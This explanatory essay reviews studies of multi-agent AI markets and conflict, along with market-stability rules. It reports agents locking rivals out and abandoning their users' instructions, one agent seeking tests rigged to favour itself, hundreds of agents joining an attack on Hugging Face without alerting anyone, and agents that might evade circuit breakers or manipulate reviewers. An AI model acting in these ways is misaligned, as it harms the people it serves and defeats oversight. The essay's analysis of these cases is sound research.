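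Capability helps an agent work out when holding back makes sense, but doesn't determine whether it does. For each level of strength, the language models in *Ex Machina* calculated almost perfectly how many other investors would have to leave before staying became a mistake (about 13 at a strength of 0.55). They still made different choices, because their instructions didn't specify how many others to expect to leave. Models stayed if they expected everyone to cooperate, and left if they planned for the worst or assumed the others would choose at random.

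## What happens when groups of AI agents come under stress?

Few researchers have simulated groups of AI agents to see which ones withdraw under stress. Such simulations should show this more clearly than exchange records do, because they can record every offer, refusal and exit.

### A risk score that misses an empty market

In SWARM, the simulation framework by Aiersilan and Savitt, agents propose deals to one another over many rounds. Each deal gets a soft label, *p*, the estimated probability that it is beneficial. The estimate starts from a score:

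score = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement,

where each part runs from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good). SWARM then turns the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−2 × score)).

Suppose a deal achieves its whole task, needs no rework, passes every check and leaves the other party's engagement unchanged. Its score is 0.8, so *p* is 83 percent. If someone has to redo the work once, the rework part of the score drops from 1 to −0.4 and *p* falls to 74 percent.

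SWARM's toxicity rate measures how harmful accepted deals are likely to be. It is the average of 1 − *p* over those deals and is unrelated to order-flow toxicity in markets. The quality gap is the average *p* of accepted deals minus the average *p* of rejected ones.

Say agents accept three deals with *p* of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and reject two with 0.8 and 0.9. The accepted deals average 0.70, so the toxicity rate is 0.30. The rejected deals average 0.85, so the quality gap is −0.15, which means the agents turned down better deals, on average, than they accepted. But if the best agents stopped proposing deals altogether, the gap would not reflect their missing deals, because it counts only deals that were accepted or rejected.

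The toxicity rate has a similar limitation, because it leaves out rounds without deals. In one scenario, four honest agents shared a market with four that tried to do harm. After an early burst of harmful activity, trading fell to zero and never resumed. The toxicity rate for the whole run was still 0.308, almost the same as the 0.300 in a baseline market with three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver. A market that closes after one round of trading can therefore score the same as one that trades in every round.

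Total welfare, the agents' combined gains, fell from 181 in the baseline to 110. This drop understates the loss, because the scenario had more agents than the baseline and each beneficial deal was worth 3 instead of 2.

The agents in this scenario didn't choose to leave. SWARM suspends agents whose recent deals look too harmful, and Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the shutdown to such safety rules. A suspension rule can also remove the wrong agents. In a separate test, the market's toxicity rate was 0.300 when the limit for suspension was a toxicity of 0.35, but 0.335 with a stricter limit of 0.20. Honest agents' own deals average a *p* of about 0.74, or a toxicity of 0.26, so the stricter limit would suspend many honest agents too, which may be why it made the market more toxic.

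SWARM's main experiments can't show whether agents would withdraw by choice, because most of the agents follow fixed scripts. When Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents for the harm their deals were expected to cause, total welfare fell from 262 with no charge to −67 with the full charge, while the toxicity rate stayed at 0.315. The agents kept making the same deals at a loss because their scripts had no instruction to stop.

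In a companion simulation with the full charge, agents could adjust their standard for accepting a deal. The toxicity rate was 34 percent lower and welfare was 137 percent higher than with a fixed standard. Refusing some deals therefore helped, which is a reason not to treat every refusal as a loss to the group.

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they have not calibrated the soft labels, so nobody knows whether deals with a *p* of 74 percent turn out well 74 percent of the time.

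They also tested a language model, GPT-4o Mini, in a market with deceptive agents, and it refused about 73 of 80 trades. They see this as a sensible response to partners who can't be trusted. GPT-4o Mini withdrew almost completely, though it is a small model and was far from the most capable available. But they report no result for a stronger model in the same market, so the test can't show whether capability makes refusal more likely. GPT-4o Mini may have judged its partners well, or it may be reluctant to trade with anyone.

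### When agents have incompatible instructions

Conflict puts a different kind of stress on a group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model it tested. An episode could end in four ways:

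- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refuse to go on.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on how to resolve the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going when time runs out.

Passivity is the closest match to the claim that capable agents withdraw and leave others to decide. Two agents stop when they see that continuing would do damage, and the program ends up in the language of the agent that continued.

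With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, so at most about 2 percent could have ended through passivity. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, so fewer than half ended through a truce or passivity. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The stronger models did not generally leave when conflict arose, but they weren't always gentler either. Anthropic found that Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace with them. It concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better.

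A truce can also involve withdrawal. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest over which language ran the program best, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. In one episode, the eventual winner had looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its language. In many other successful truces, the agents asked a person to step in, which prevents the most stubborn agent from deciding the outcome.

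Each episode used copies of a single model, so the agent that remained after the other two became passive was no cruder than they were. The experiment can show that some agents give up before others, but not that capability is the reason.

In other experiments by Anthropic, agents held back in less obvious ways. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files and got in each other's way. In groups of 80, the Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus agents proposed 980, but both completed few of them. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely by keeping to files they had written themselves.

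In a sense, these stronger models had withdrawn from shared work. But Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, worked on shared files and still completed most of its changes, so better models don't have to avoid one another to complete their work.

Agents may also keep quiet about what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts given to all four agents favored the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favored the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 percent.

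Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people often fail to mention what only they know, or drop it once everyone else seems to agree. An agent that does this still votes, so counting participants would not reveal that the group has lost the agent's information. The strongest model had this problem least, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

Scarcity made agents take part too much, as in Johnson's experiments with a scarce resource. In one run, agents had to share a system with limited room for jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

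Refusal was also rare in July 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unauthorised message board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active at the time joined in, one refused outright, and none alerted a person. Many of the agents that didn't join were therefore probably inactive during the attack rather than unwilling.

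### Selling everything or doing nothing

Shareholders can leave a market by selling, which can hurt those who stay. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how three language models respond to bad news. Each model managed 300 shares and received recent prices, its own profit or loss, and sometimes a headline. It could then buy, sell or hold. The table shows how often each model sold after false news, some invented for the test and some taken from real hoaxes.

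| False news | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report of an accounting investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Press release about the company Emulex (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from a hacked news agency account (2013) | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

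When the models sold, they usually sold everything. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the news agency tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the fake press release, so its caution in the other cases may not reflect good judgement of uncertainty.

Recognising a particular hoax is also different from judging a source well. Wang and Saxena had replaced Barack Obama's name in the news agency tweet with "the President". When they restored his name, Gemini sold only 28 percent of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax.

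With no headline, the models reacted differently to prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 percent and its shares were already worth less than it had paid for them. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that made decisions at these rates into a simulated market for one asset, worth $100. The market also had value traders, who knew the asset's worth and bought 80 shares per second for each dollar the price was below $100.

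This lets us estimate how far the price will fall. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second. The value traders buy that many when the price is $2.50 too low, which is close to the 2.6 percent fall in the simulation. But 400 agents with 300 shares each also own 120,000 shares. If they all sell within four minutes, the time each agent takes between decisions, they sell 500 per second, and the price has to be more than $6 too low for the value traders to buy that many.

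The average fall after the invented headline was even larger, at about 9.6 percent, although the headline did not reach every agent. The fall was this large partly because each agent sold its shares in a single order. With 200 agents, about 90 percent of runs ended in a crash (a fall of at least 5 percent), but none did when each agent split its sale into four orders.

### What changes when the traders differ

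Some of Wang and Saxena's runs combined all three models in equal numbers. After the invented headline, the market crashed in 92 percent of these runs with 200 agents and in all of them with 400. Mixing models gave little protection because all three usually sold in response to the headline.

The mixture helped more when the shock came from outside, in the form of a large selling program like the one in 2010. That program lowered the price by 9.2 percent when there were no AI agents. With 400 agents, the fall was:

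| AI agents in the market | Largest fall in price |
|---|---|
| Luna only | 9.2% |
| Gemini only | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek only | 17.3% |
| All three models | 12.8% |

The mixture's result is close to 12.4 percent, the average of the three separate results. Luna's agents did nothing during the fall, which kept a third of the agents' shares out of the selling but didn't give the other agents control of the price. Owners who do nothing leave the market no worse off, unlike market makers, who take their bids away when they become inactive.

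The simulation also roughly shows what happens when informed traders leave. Without AI agents, halving the value traders' buying doubled the fall from 9.2 to 18.4 percent. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall grew from 17.3 to 31.6 percent. These results support the link between withdrawal and worse outcomes, although they follow almost directly from how the simulation sets prices. Wang and Saxena imposed the cut in buying, so the results don't show whether informed traders would choose to leave.

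After the headline, differences in timing mattered more than differences between models. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs. With 600 agents, the rate was back to 97 percent.

The fall after the outside shock deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 percent when DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes. Deciding more often gave them more chances to sell before value traders could absorb their earlier sales.

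The way an agent leaves also matters. Wang and Saxena tried a rule that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent. In the outside shock, this removed all the extra damage from DeepSeek agents and brought the price fall back to 9.2 percent. When a rule instead made agents sell their shares at the same 3 percent loss, each wave of selling pushed more agents past the limit, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

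These populations mix models with different habits, but Wang and Saxena did not measure the models' general ability. Most of the simulated agents used decision rates measured beforehand, so they could react to one another only through the price. When Luna made live decisions in the ten minutes after the headline, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same as with the measured rates.

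### Do stronger models make steadier markets?

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten and colleagues compare 20 language models on how well they keep a market working. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to four things: stable prices without bankruptcies, spotting and avoiding fraud, market survival, and the agents' profits. These are nine of the results:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
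| Qwen 3.5, trained for these markets | 9 billion | 0.79 |
| Hermes 3 | 405 billion | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not public | 0.60 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5, without that training | 9 billion | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not public | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.28 |
| Hermes 4 | 405 billion | 0.18 |

Size doesn't guarantee a good score. Hermes 3 and its successor, Hermes 4, are the same size but rank near opposite ends of the list. However, size is only a rough guide to capability. The trained model also had an advantage, because its training rewarded much the same behaviour as the score does.

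The two markets in *Agent Bazaar* also require different skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its firms solvent while Gemini 3 Flash mostly did not, but Gemini was better than Sonnet or GPT-5.4 at avoiding dishonest sellers in the used-car market. So a model that keeps prices stable may be easier to cheat.

Karten and colleagues also tested whether a few careful firms can stabilize a market. They instructed some of the five competing firms to keep prices above cost, whatever the others did. When customers compared three shops and three of the five firms were careful, more than 80 percent of the firms run by Gemini and GPT-5.4 still went bankrupt. Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7 percent only when all five firms were careful.

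Customers chose the cheapest shop they saw, so firms selling below cost took the business and could set the price without the careful firms leaving. The inattentive dealer likewise won business by quoting prices that were too generous. When the rules favour whoever makes the most reckless offer, crude agents may decide outcomes even if capable ones don't withdraw.

The survival rate of ordinary firms competing alongside the 9-billion-parameter model rose from zero to 68 percent after the model was trained, because the trained firms held their prices at a level where others could also make money. This is some of the best evidence that keeping well-behaved agents in a market can help everyone else. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the number of firms playing the careful role also changed during training.

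### Which studies could show who withdraws?

To test the claim directly, researchers would have to put stronger and weaker agents in one group, let them leave, and record who did. None of these studies does all of that:

| Study | Agents mixed in one group | What it shows about taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan and Savitt | Scripted agents with different conduct | Total activity, including a shutdown caused by safety rules |
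| Anthropic, conflict experiment | None; copies of one model | How each conflict ended |
| Wang and Saxena | Three models, not ranked by ability | How often each model sold, bought or held |
| Karten and colleagues | Trained and untrained versions of one model | How often a trained buyer dealt with honest sellers |
| Wijk and colleagues | Two OpenAI models, one making up about 95% of the group | Who joined the attack, and one clear refusal |

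The used-car market resembles this pattern in one respect. During training, a single trained buyer shopped alongside 11 untrained ones. It bought from honest sellers between 17 and 33 percent of the time, which Karten and colleagues describe as cautious but still active. They give no comparable figure for the untrained buyers, so it isn't clear whether the trained buyer was more reluctant to buy than they were.

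DigiconAsia reports on an experiment in which the company Emergence AI simulated towns of ten agents each. One town used a mix of models. The aim was to compare the towns' stability, and such a comparison can't show which agents in the mixed town stopped contributing.

Two studies of scarce resources mixed stronger and weaker models. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, every agent had to choose a side in every round, so none could withdraw. *The Energy Society* recorded agents' activity and found that larger models became less active when jobs were scarce.

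Of these experiments, that result comes closest to the claim. But agents in that simulation need energy to act, so the larger models may have run short of it rather than chosen to stop.

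## What keeps capable agents taking part, or limits the harm when they leave?

Since the Flash Crash, regulators have given market makers a duty to stay in the market and rewards for doing so, and have limited how far prices can move if they leave. Many proposals for AI agents borrow from these rules.

### Duties to quote and payment for staying

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that regularly make markets by algorithm to sign agreements to keep doing so. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (European Commission, 2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm to sign one with an exchange if it quotes buying and selling prices there for at least half the trading day on half the days in a month. The firm must then quote for at least half of every trading day and keep the gap between the two prices within a maximum that the exchange sets.

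This duty targets withdrawal, and the maximum spread stops a firm from meeting it with a stub quote. But a firm can still be absent for more than four hours of an eight-and-a-half-hour session, easily long enough to miss falls like those in Paris. A firm could also avoid having to sign an agreement by quoting slightly less often.

The duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, such as when extreme volatility triggers safeguards for most of the instruments in a section of the market. It also lapses for a firm with a faulty data feed or trouble meeting margin requirements. Scheduled news doesn't count as exceptional. The duty is therefore weakest in very broad shocks, when fast traders also seem least likely to support prices.

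Exchanges must publicly announce most of these exceptional circumstances. The announcements let firms know when the circumstances apply, but like a public toxicity alarm, they could also lead every market maker to leave at the same time.

The Toronto results suggest that duties can work in ordinary conditions. The Paris data come from 2013, so they can't show whether the EU rule has made a difference in a crisis.

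Paying firms to stay can offset the cost of taking part. In the earlier example of ten agents with a shared goal, a capable agent's help was worth 20 to the group but only 2 to the agent, which left when its expected loss rose to 5. A payment of 4 would keep it there, and the other nine would still be 14 better off in total. But if its expected loss rose to 25, keeping it would cost more than the group gained.

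Payment has to depend on the agent staying during stress. Suppose a market maker expects to lose €5,000 in each of ten crises a year. A flat annual fee of €50,000 would cover its losses, but once a crisis began, the firm could leave, avoid the €5,000 loss and keep the fee. Paying it slightly more than €5,000 for each crisis in which it keeps quoting would remove the incentive to leave.

The European Commission requires exchanges to offer rewards for quoting under stress in the most actively traded shares and funds and in related derivatives. The minutes after a trading halt must count as stress, which is useful because firms hesitated to return after their systems paused in the Flash Crash. But exchanges choose the amounts, and the rebates in Paris were tiny compared with the losses. In Aldridge's model, a slightly wider spread kept market makers in the market for much longer, but this result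 is theoretical. Payment also does little to keep a firm quoting once it has reached its risk limits.

### Limits on bad prices

The US ban on stub quotes affects outcomes by changing which offers remain after firms stop trying to trade. Since December 2010, market makers in large US shares have had to keep their quotes within 8 percent of the best price on any exchange for most of the day. If the best bid is $40, a market maker has to bid at least $36.80.

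The duty covers only 100 shares, so a large sale can still use up several market makers' bids at once. The minimum bid price also falls as the best bid falls. The ban doesn't apply to an investor's forgotten order at $20, so a crude order can still set the price.

Price bands prevent anyone from trading most large US shares more than 5 percent away from the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. With an average price of $40, the lower limit would be $38, so the bands would have prevented the one-cent sales of Accenture shares.

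Price bands and the ban on stub quotes did not prevent serious disruption on 24 August 2015, when exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds. A pause prevents some trades at absurd prices, but it also stops arbitrageurs from correcting the paused fund's price.

Other halts stop the whole market. The five-second pause in the E-mini is the most encouraging case, because buyers returned and the price soon rose. In March 2020, US share trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days after the S&P 500 fell 7 percent. On one of those days the index still closed down 12 percent, though it might have fallen further without the pause.

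Circuit breakers worked much worse in China. From January 2016, a 5 percent fall in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January, the index reached the 7 percent limit within minutes of reopening after the first halt, and the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to rush before the market closed.

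These cases suggest that a halt helps most when buyers exist but need time to arrive. It can't do much when most people in the market want to sell.

### Proposals for markets of AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that act in steps. If agents suddenly began making far more transactions, the system could first raise their fees or limit their speed. In a serious case, it could pause all non-essential activity until overseers had identified the problem.

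*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, also recommends delays between an agent's decision and its effect. In its example, an insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next insurer.

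A delay would give sellers time to respond, but agents given the same delay would still arrive together. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, giving agents different decision cycles greatly reduced crashes with 400 agents, so varied delays might work better.

Circuit breakers work less well if agents can avoid triggering them. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any known threshold, so they want the exact triggers kept secret. European regulators are moving toward disclosure for share trading. The *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, contains draft standards for circuit breakers. The draft would require trading venues to disclose information about their circuit breakers, according to *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

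A secret trigger for trading halts is harder to exploit, but it also makes taking part riskier, as uncertainty about cancelled trades did in the Flash Crash. Exchanges could reduce this risk by publishing what happens to unfinished trades in a halt without revealing the exact trigger.

Entry standards are one of the few remedies that address the quality of the agents left behind. Tomašev and colleagues would admit only agents that are certified as resistant to attack and that overseers can reliably stop, and would retest them regularly. If the capable agents then left, those remaining would at least have met a minimum standard. But certification under normal conditions may be a poor guide to an agent's judgement in a crisis.

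Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay more for certified agents to offset the cost of safety checks. If the checks add $10 to the cost of a job and customers will pay only $4 extra, the safer agent still earns $6 less per job than its rivals.

Another of their proposals could increase withdrawal. Agents would deposit money before taking on a high-stakes task and lose it if an independent AI judge found them negligent or malicious. Suppose the deposit is $100 and the task earns $2. If a careful agent has a 1 percent chance of losing the deposit by mistake, it gains $1 on average. If stress raises that chance to 3 percent, it loses $1 on average and should decline, but an agent that doesn't notice the change will still accept.

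In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest limiting the damage by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. A crash among agents would then spread less easily to everyone else. But full separation would make the agents' market useless, because people want agents to buy real goods and services. None of these proposals for AI agents has had a large practical test.

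### A simulated market with a mediator

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules in a simulated market of 18 agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce only one of three goods. Each unit cost 1 to make, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods was worth 3. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each of the other goods made a net gain of 4.

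An agent could also cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Four scripted agents that always cheated joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. By the end of the 200 rounds, these scripted agents made up 16 of the 34 agents.

Mediation let two partners hand their trade to a neutral program that carried out the swap, so neither could cheat. The service was free, and the agents voted on the mediator's rules. The table shows the ordinary agents' average gain.

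| Condition | What it added | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A program that completes trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
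| Reputation | A public score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Paid complaints against cheats | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | Paying to punish other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Agents with access to a mediator gained 29 percent more than those that could only communicate. They used the mediator for 58 percent of trades, and nobody cheated in the trades without it. Mediation makes trading with a stranger safer, so it acts on the cost link.

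Contracts were meant to do the same but seem to have discouraged trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts available, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate. They rejected or ignored 1,448 of 4,817 proposed contracts, which Ng and Shen attribute partly to fear of the penalty. But the number of trades alone isn't a good measure of success, because the mediated market had the highest gains with only 8,330 trades.

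The governance condition included something close to a duty to take part. Its automatic regulator flagged any agent that completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, and repeated violations could lead to a three-round trading ban, which would itself keep the agent from taking part. Agents gained 7 percent more than with communication only, but the regulator also punished cheating, so the result doesn't show whether the duty helped.

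Ng and Shen then replaced the scripted cheats with language-model agents that spread distrust and made bait offers. The most damaging version cut ordinary agents' gains in the mediated market by 13 percent. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between ordinary agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367, so misaligned agents can make others withdraw from good partners as well as bad ones.

Each condition had only one run, and an earlier version of the attack raised gains by 14 percent, so differences of that size could be due to chance. Mediation's lead over communication alone is larger, but that result also needs repeating.

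The ordinary agents all used the same model and could not leave the market for good. Spoilage also took a fifth of their stored goods each round, partly to discourage them from sitting out. The simulation therefore can't show whether mediation would keep the most capable agents in a market. Mediation guarantees delivery but not a fair price. Clearing houses already guarantee most share trades, yet market makers left during the Flash Crash because they feared buying at the wrong price.

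### When every agent is right to stop

Developers often want an AI system to stop when it is unsure. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to set conditions for withdrawing their agents from dealings with outsiders, for instance when another agent behaves strangely. This is sensible for one organisation, but if many set similar conditions, a single strange event could make all their agents leave at once.

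Suppose hospitals use AI agents to buy a scarce drug on an online exchange that sells 1,000 doses each morning. The hospitals' agents normally buy 900, and resellers' simple bots buy the other 100. One morning, some of the listings look counterfeit. The hospitals' agents stop buying and alert staff, as their developers intended. The bots don't check for counterfeits, so they buy everything, and the hospitals have to pay the resellers more or go without.

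None of the hospitals' agents made a mistake, and making each one more cautious wouldn't help. The exchange could instead require the capable agents to stay, pause all the agents, or arrange for something safer to happen when agents stop.

### Requiring capable agents to stay

If the hospitals' agents have to keep buying and 5 percent of the doses are counterfeit, the hospitals will receive about 45 fake doses. Patients who get them can't be compensated as easily as a market maker who loses money.

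Most seriously, a duty to act overrides the caution that made the agent safe to use. If the agent doesn't know enough to place a good order, the rule forces it to guess, and it may do no better than the bots.

A duty to keep taking part is more reasonable when mistakes are small, the agent's owner can afford them and the group gains more than the agent loses. Market making often meets these conditions, but buying medicine doesn't. A milder duty would require agents to report their doubts instead of leaving silently. Such reports would have helped in the prediction-market example.

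### Pausing everyone together

If the exchange stops all sales, the bots can't buy the hospitals' doses, but nobody else can get the drug either. Suppose a pause does 10 units of harm by delaying treatment and prevents 60 units if the listings are counterfeit. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of counterfeits is above one in six. The alarm in the earlier example gave 9 correct warnings and 300 false ones, so only about 3% were correct, which is far too unreliable to justify a pause.

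Even a well-timed pause fails if it doesn't reach everyone. The resellers could move to another exchange, and the agents with the worst aims have the most reason to leave. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that ordered such a halt from liability for the disruption.

A pause can miss agents even within one organisation. Reid and colleagues describe a supervising agent that shuts down while the agents it started keep working without supervision. If the supervisor is the more capable agent, this could directly leave cruder agents to decide outcomes. The researchers recommend passing every shutdown order on to the agents a supervisor started, and giving each of those agents a time limit in case the order doesn't arrive.

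### A safe default or a handover to people

The exchange could instead reserve 900 doses for the hospitals whenever their agents stop, and hold those doses until a person has checked the listings. The bots could still buy their usual 100. The hospitals would get their doses late, and the exchange would pay for staff and for a reserve it rarely used.

Staff may also be unable to keep up with the cases agents refer to them. Suppose the hospitals' agents make 2,000 decisions an hour and refer 2 percent of them, or 40, to staff who can check 60 an hour. If a shock raises the share to 20 percent, 400 cases arrive each hour and the queue grows by 340. After three hours, 1,020 cases are waiting. Once referrals return to normal, staff can clear only 20 cases an hour from the backlog, so clearing it takes 51 hours.

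Reid and colleagues suggest sending people only decisions that are high-stakes, unusual or hard to reverse, and slowing the agents down when reviewers reach their limit. This helps with the review queue, but it doesn't address a deeper concern raised by Tomašev and colleagues, that highly capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers. *Virtual Agent Economies*, also by Tomašev and colleagues, adds that people often won't be able to intervene in real time, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

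The default therefore has to be safe even if nobody responds for hours. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, stopping after a loss was a much safer default than selling everything. But a default that is safe in one crisis can be harmful in another. Reserving doses for hospitals, for example, would be a mistake if the resellers were supplying clinics that had run out.

People may also trigger a default on purpose if they can profit from it. A reseller could post fake listings to make the hospitals' agents stop, then take the whole supply. The reseller would gain nothing if the exchange reserved the hospitals' doses whenever their agents stopped.
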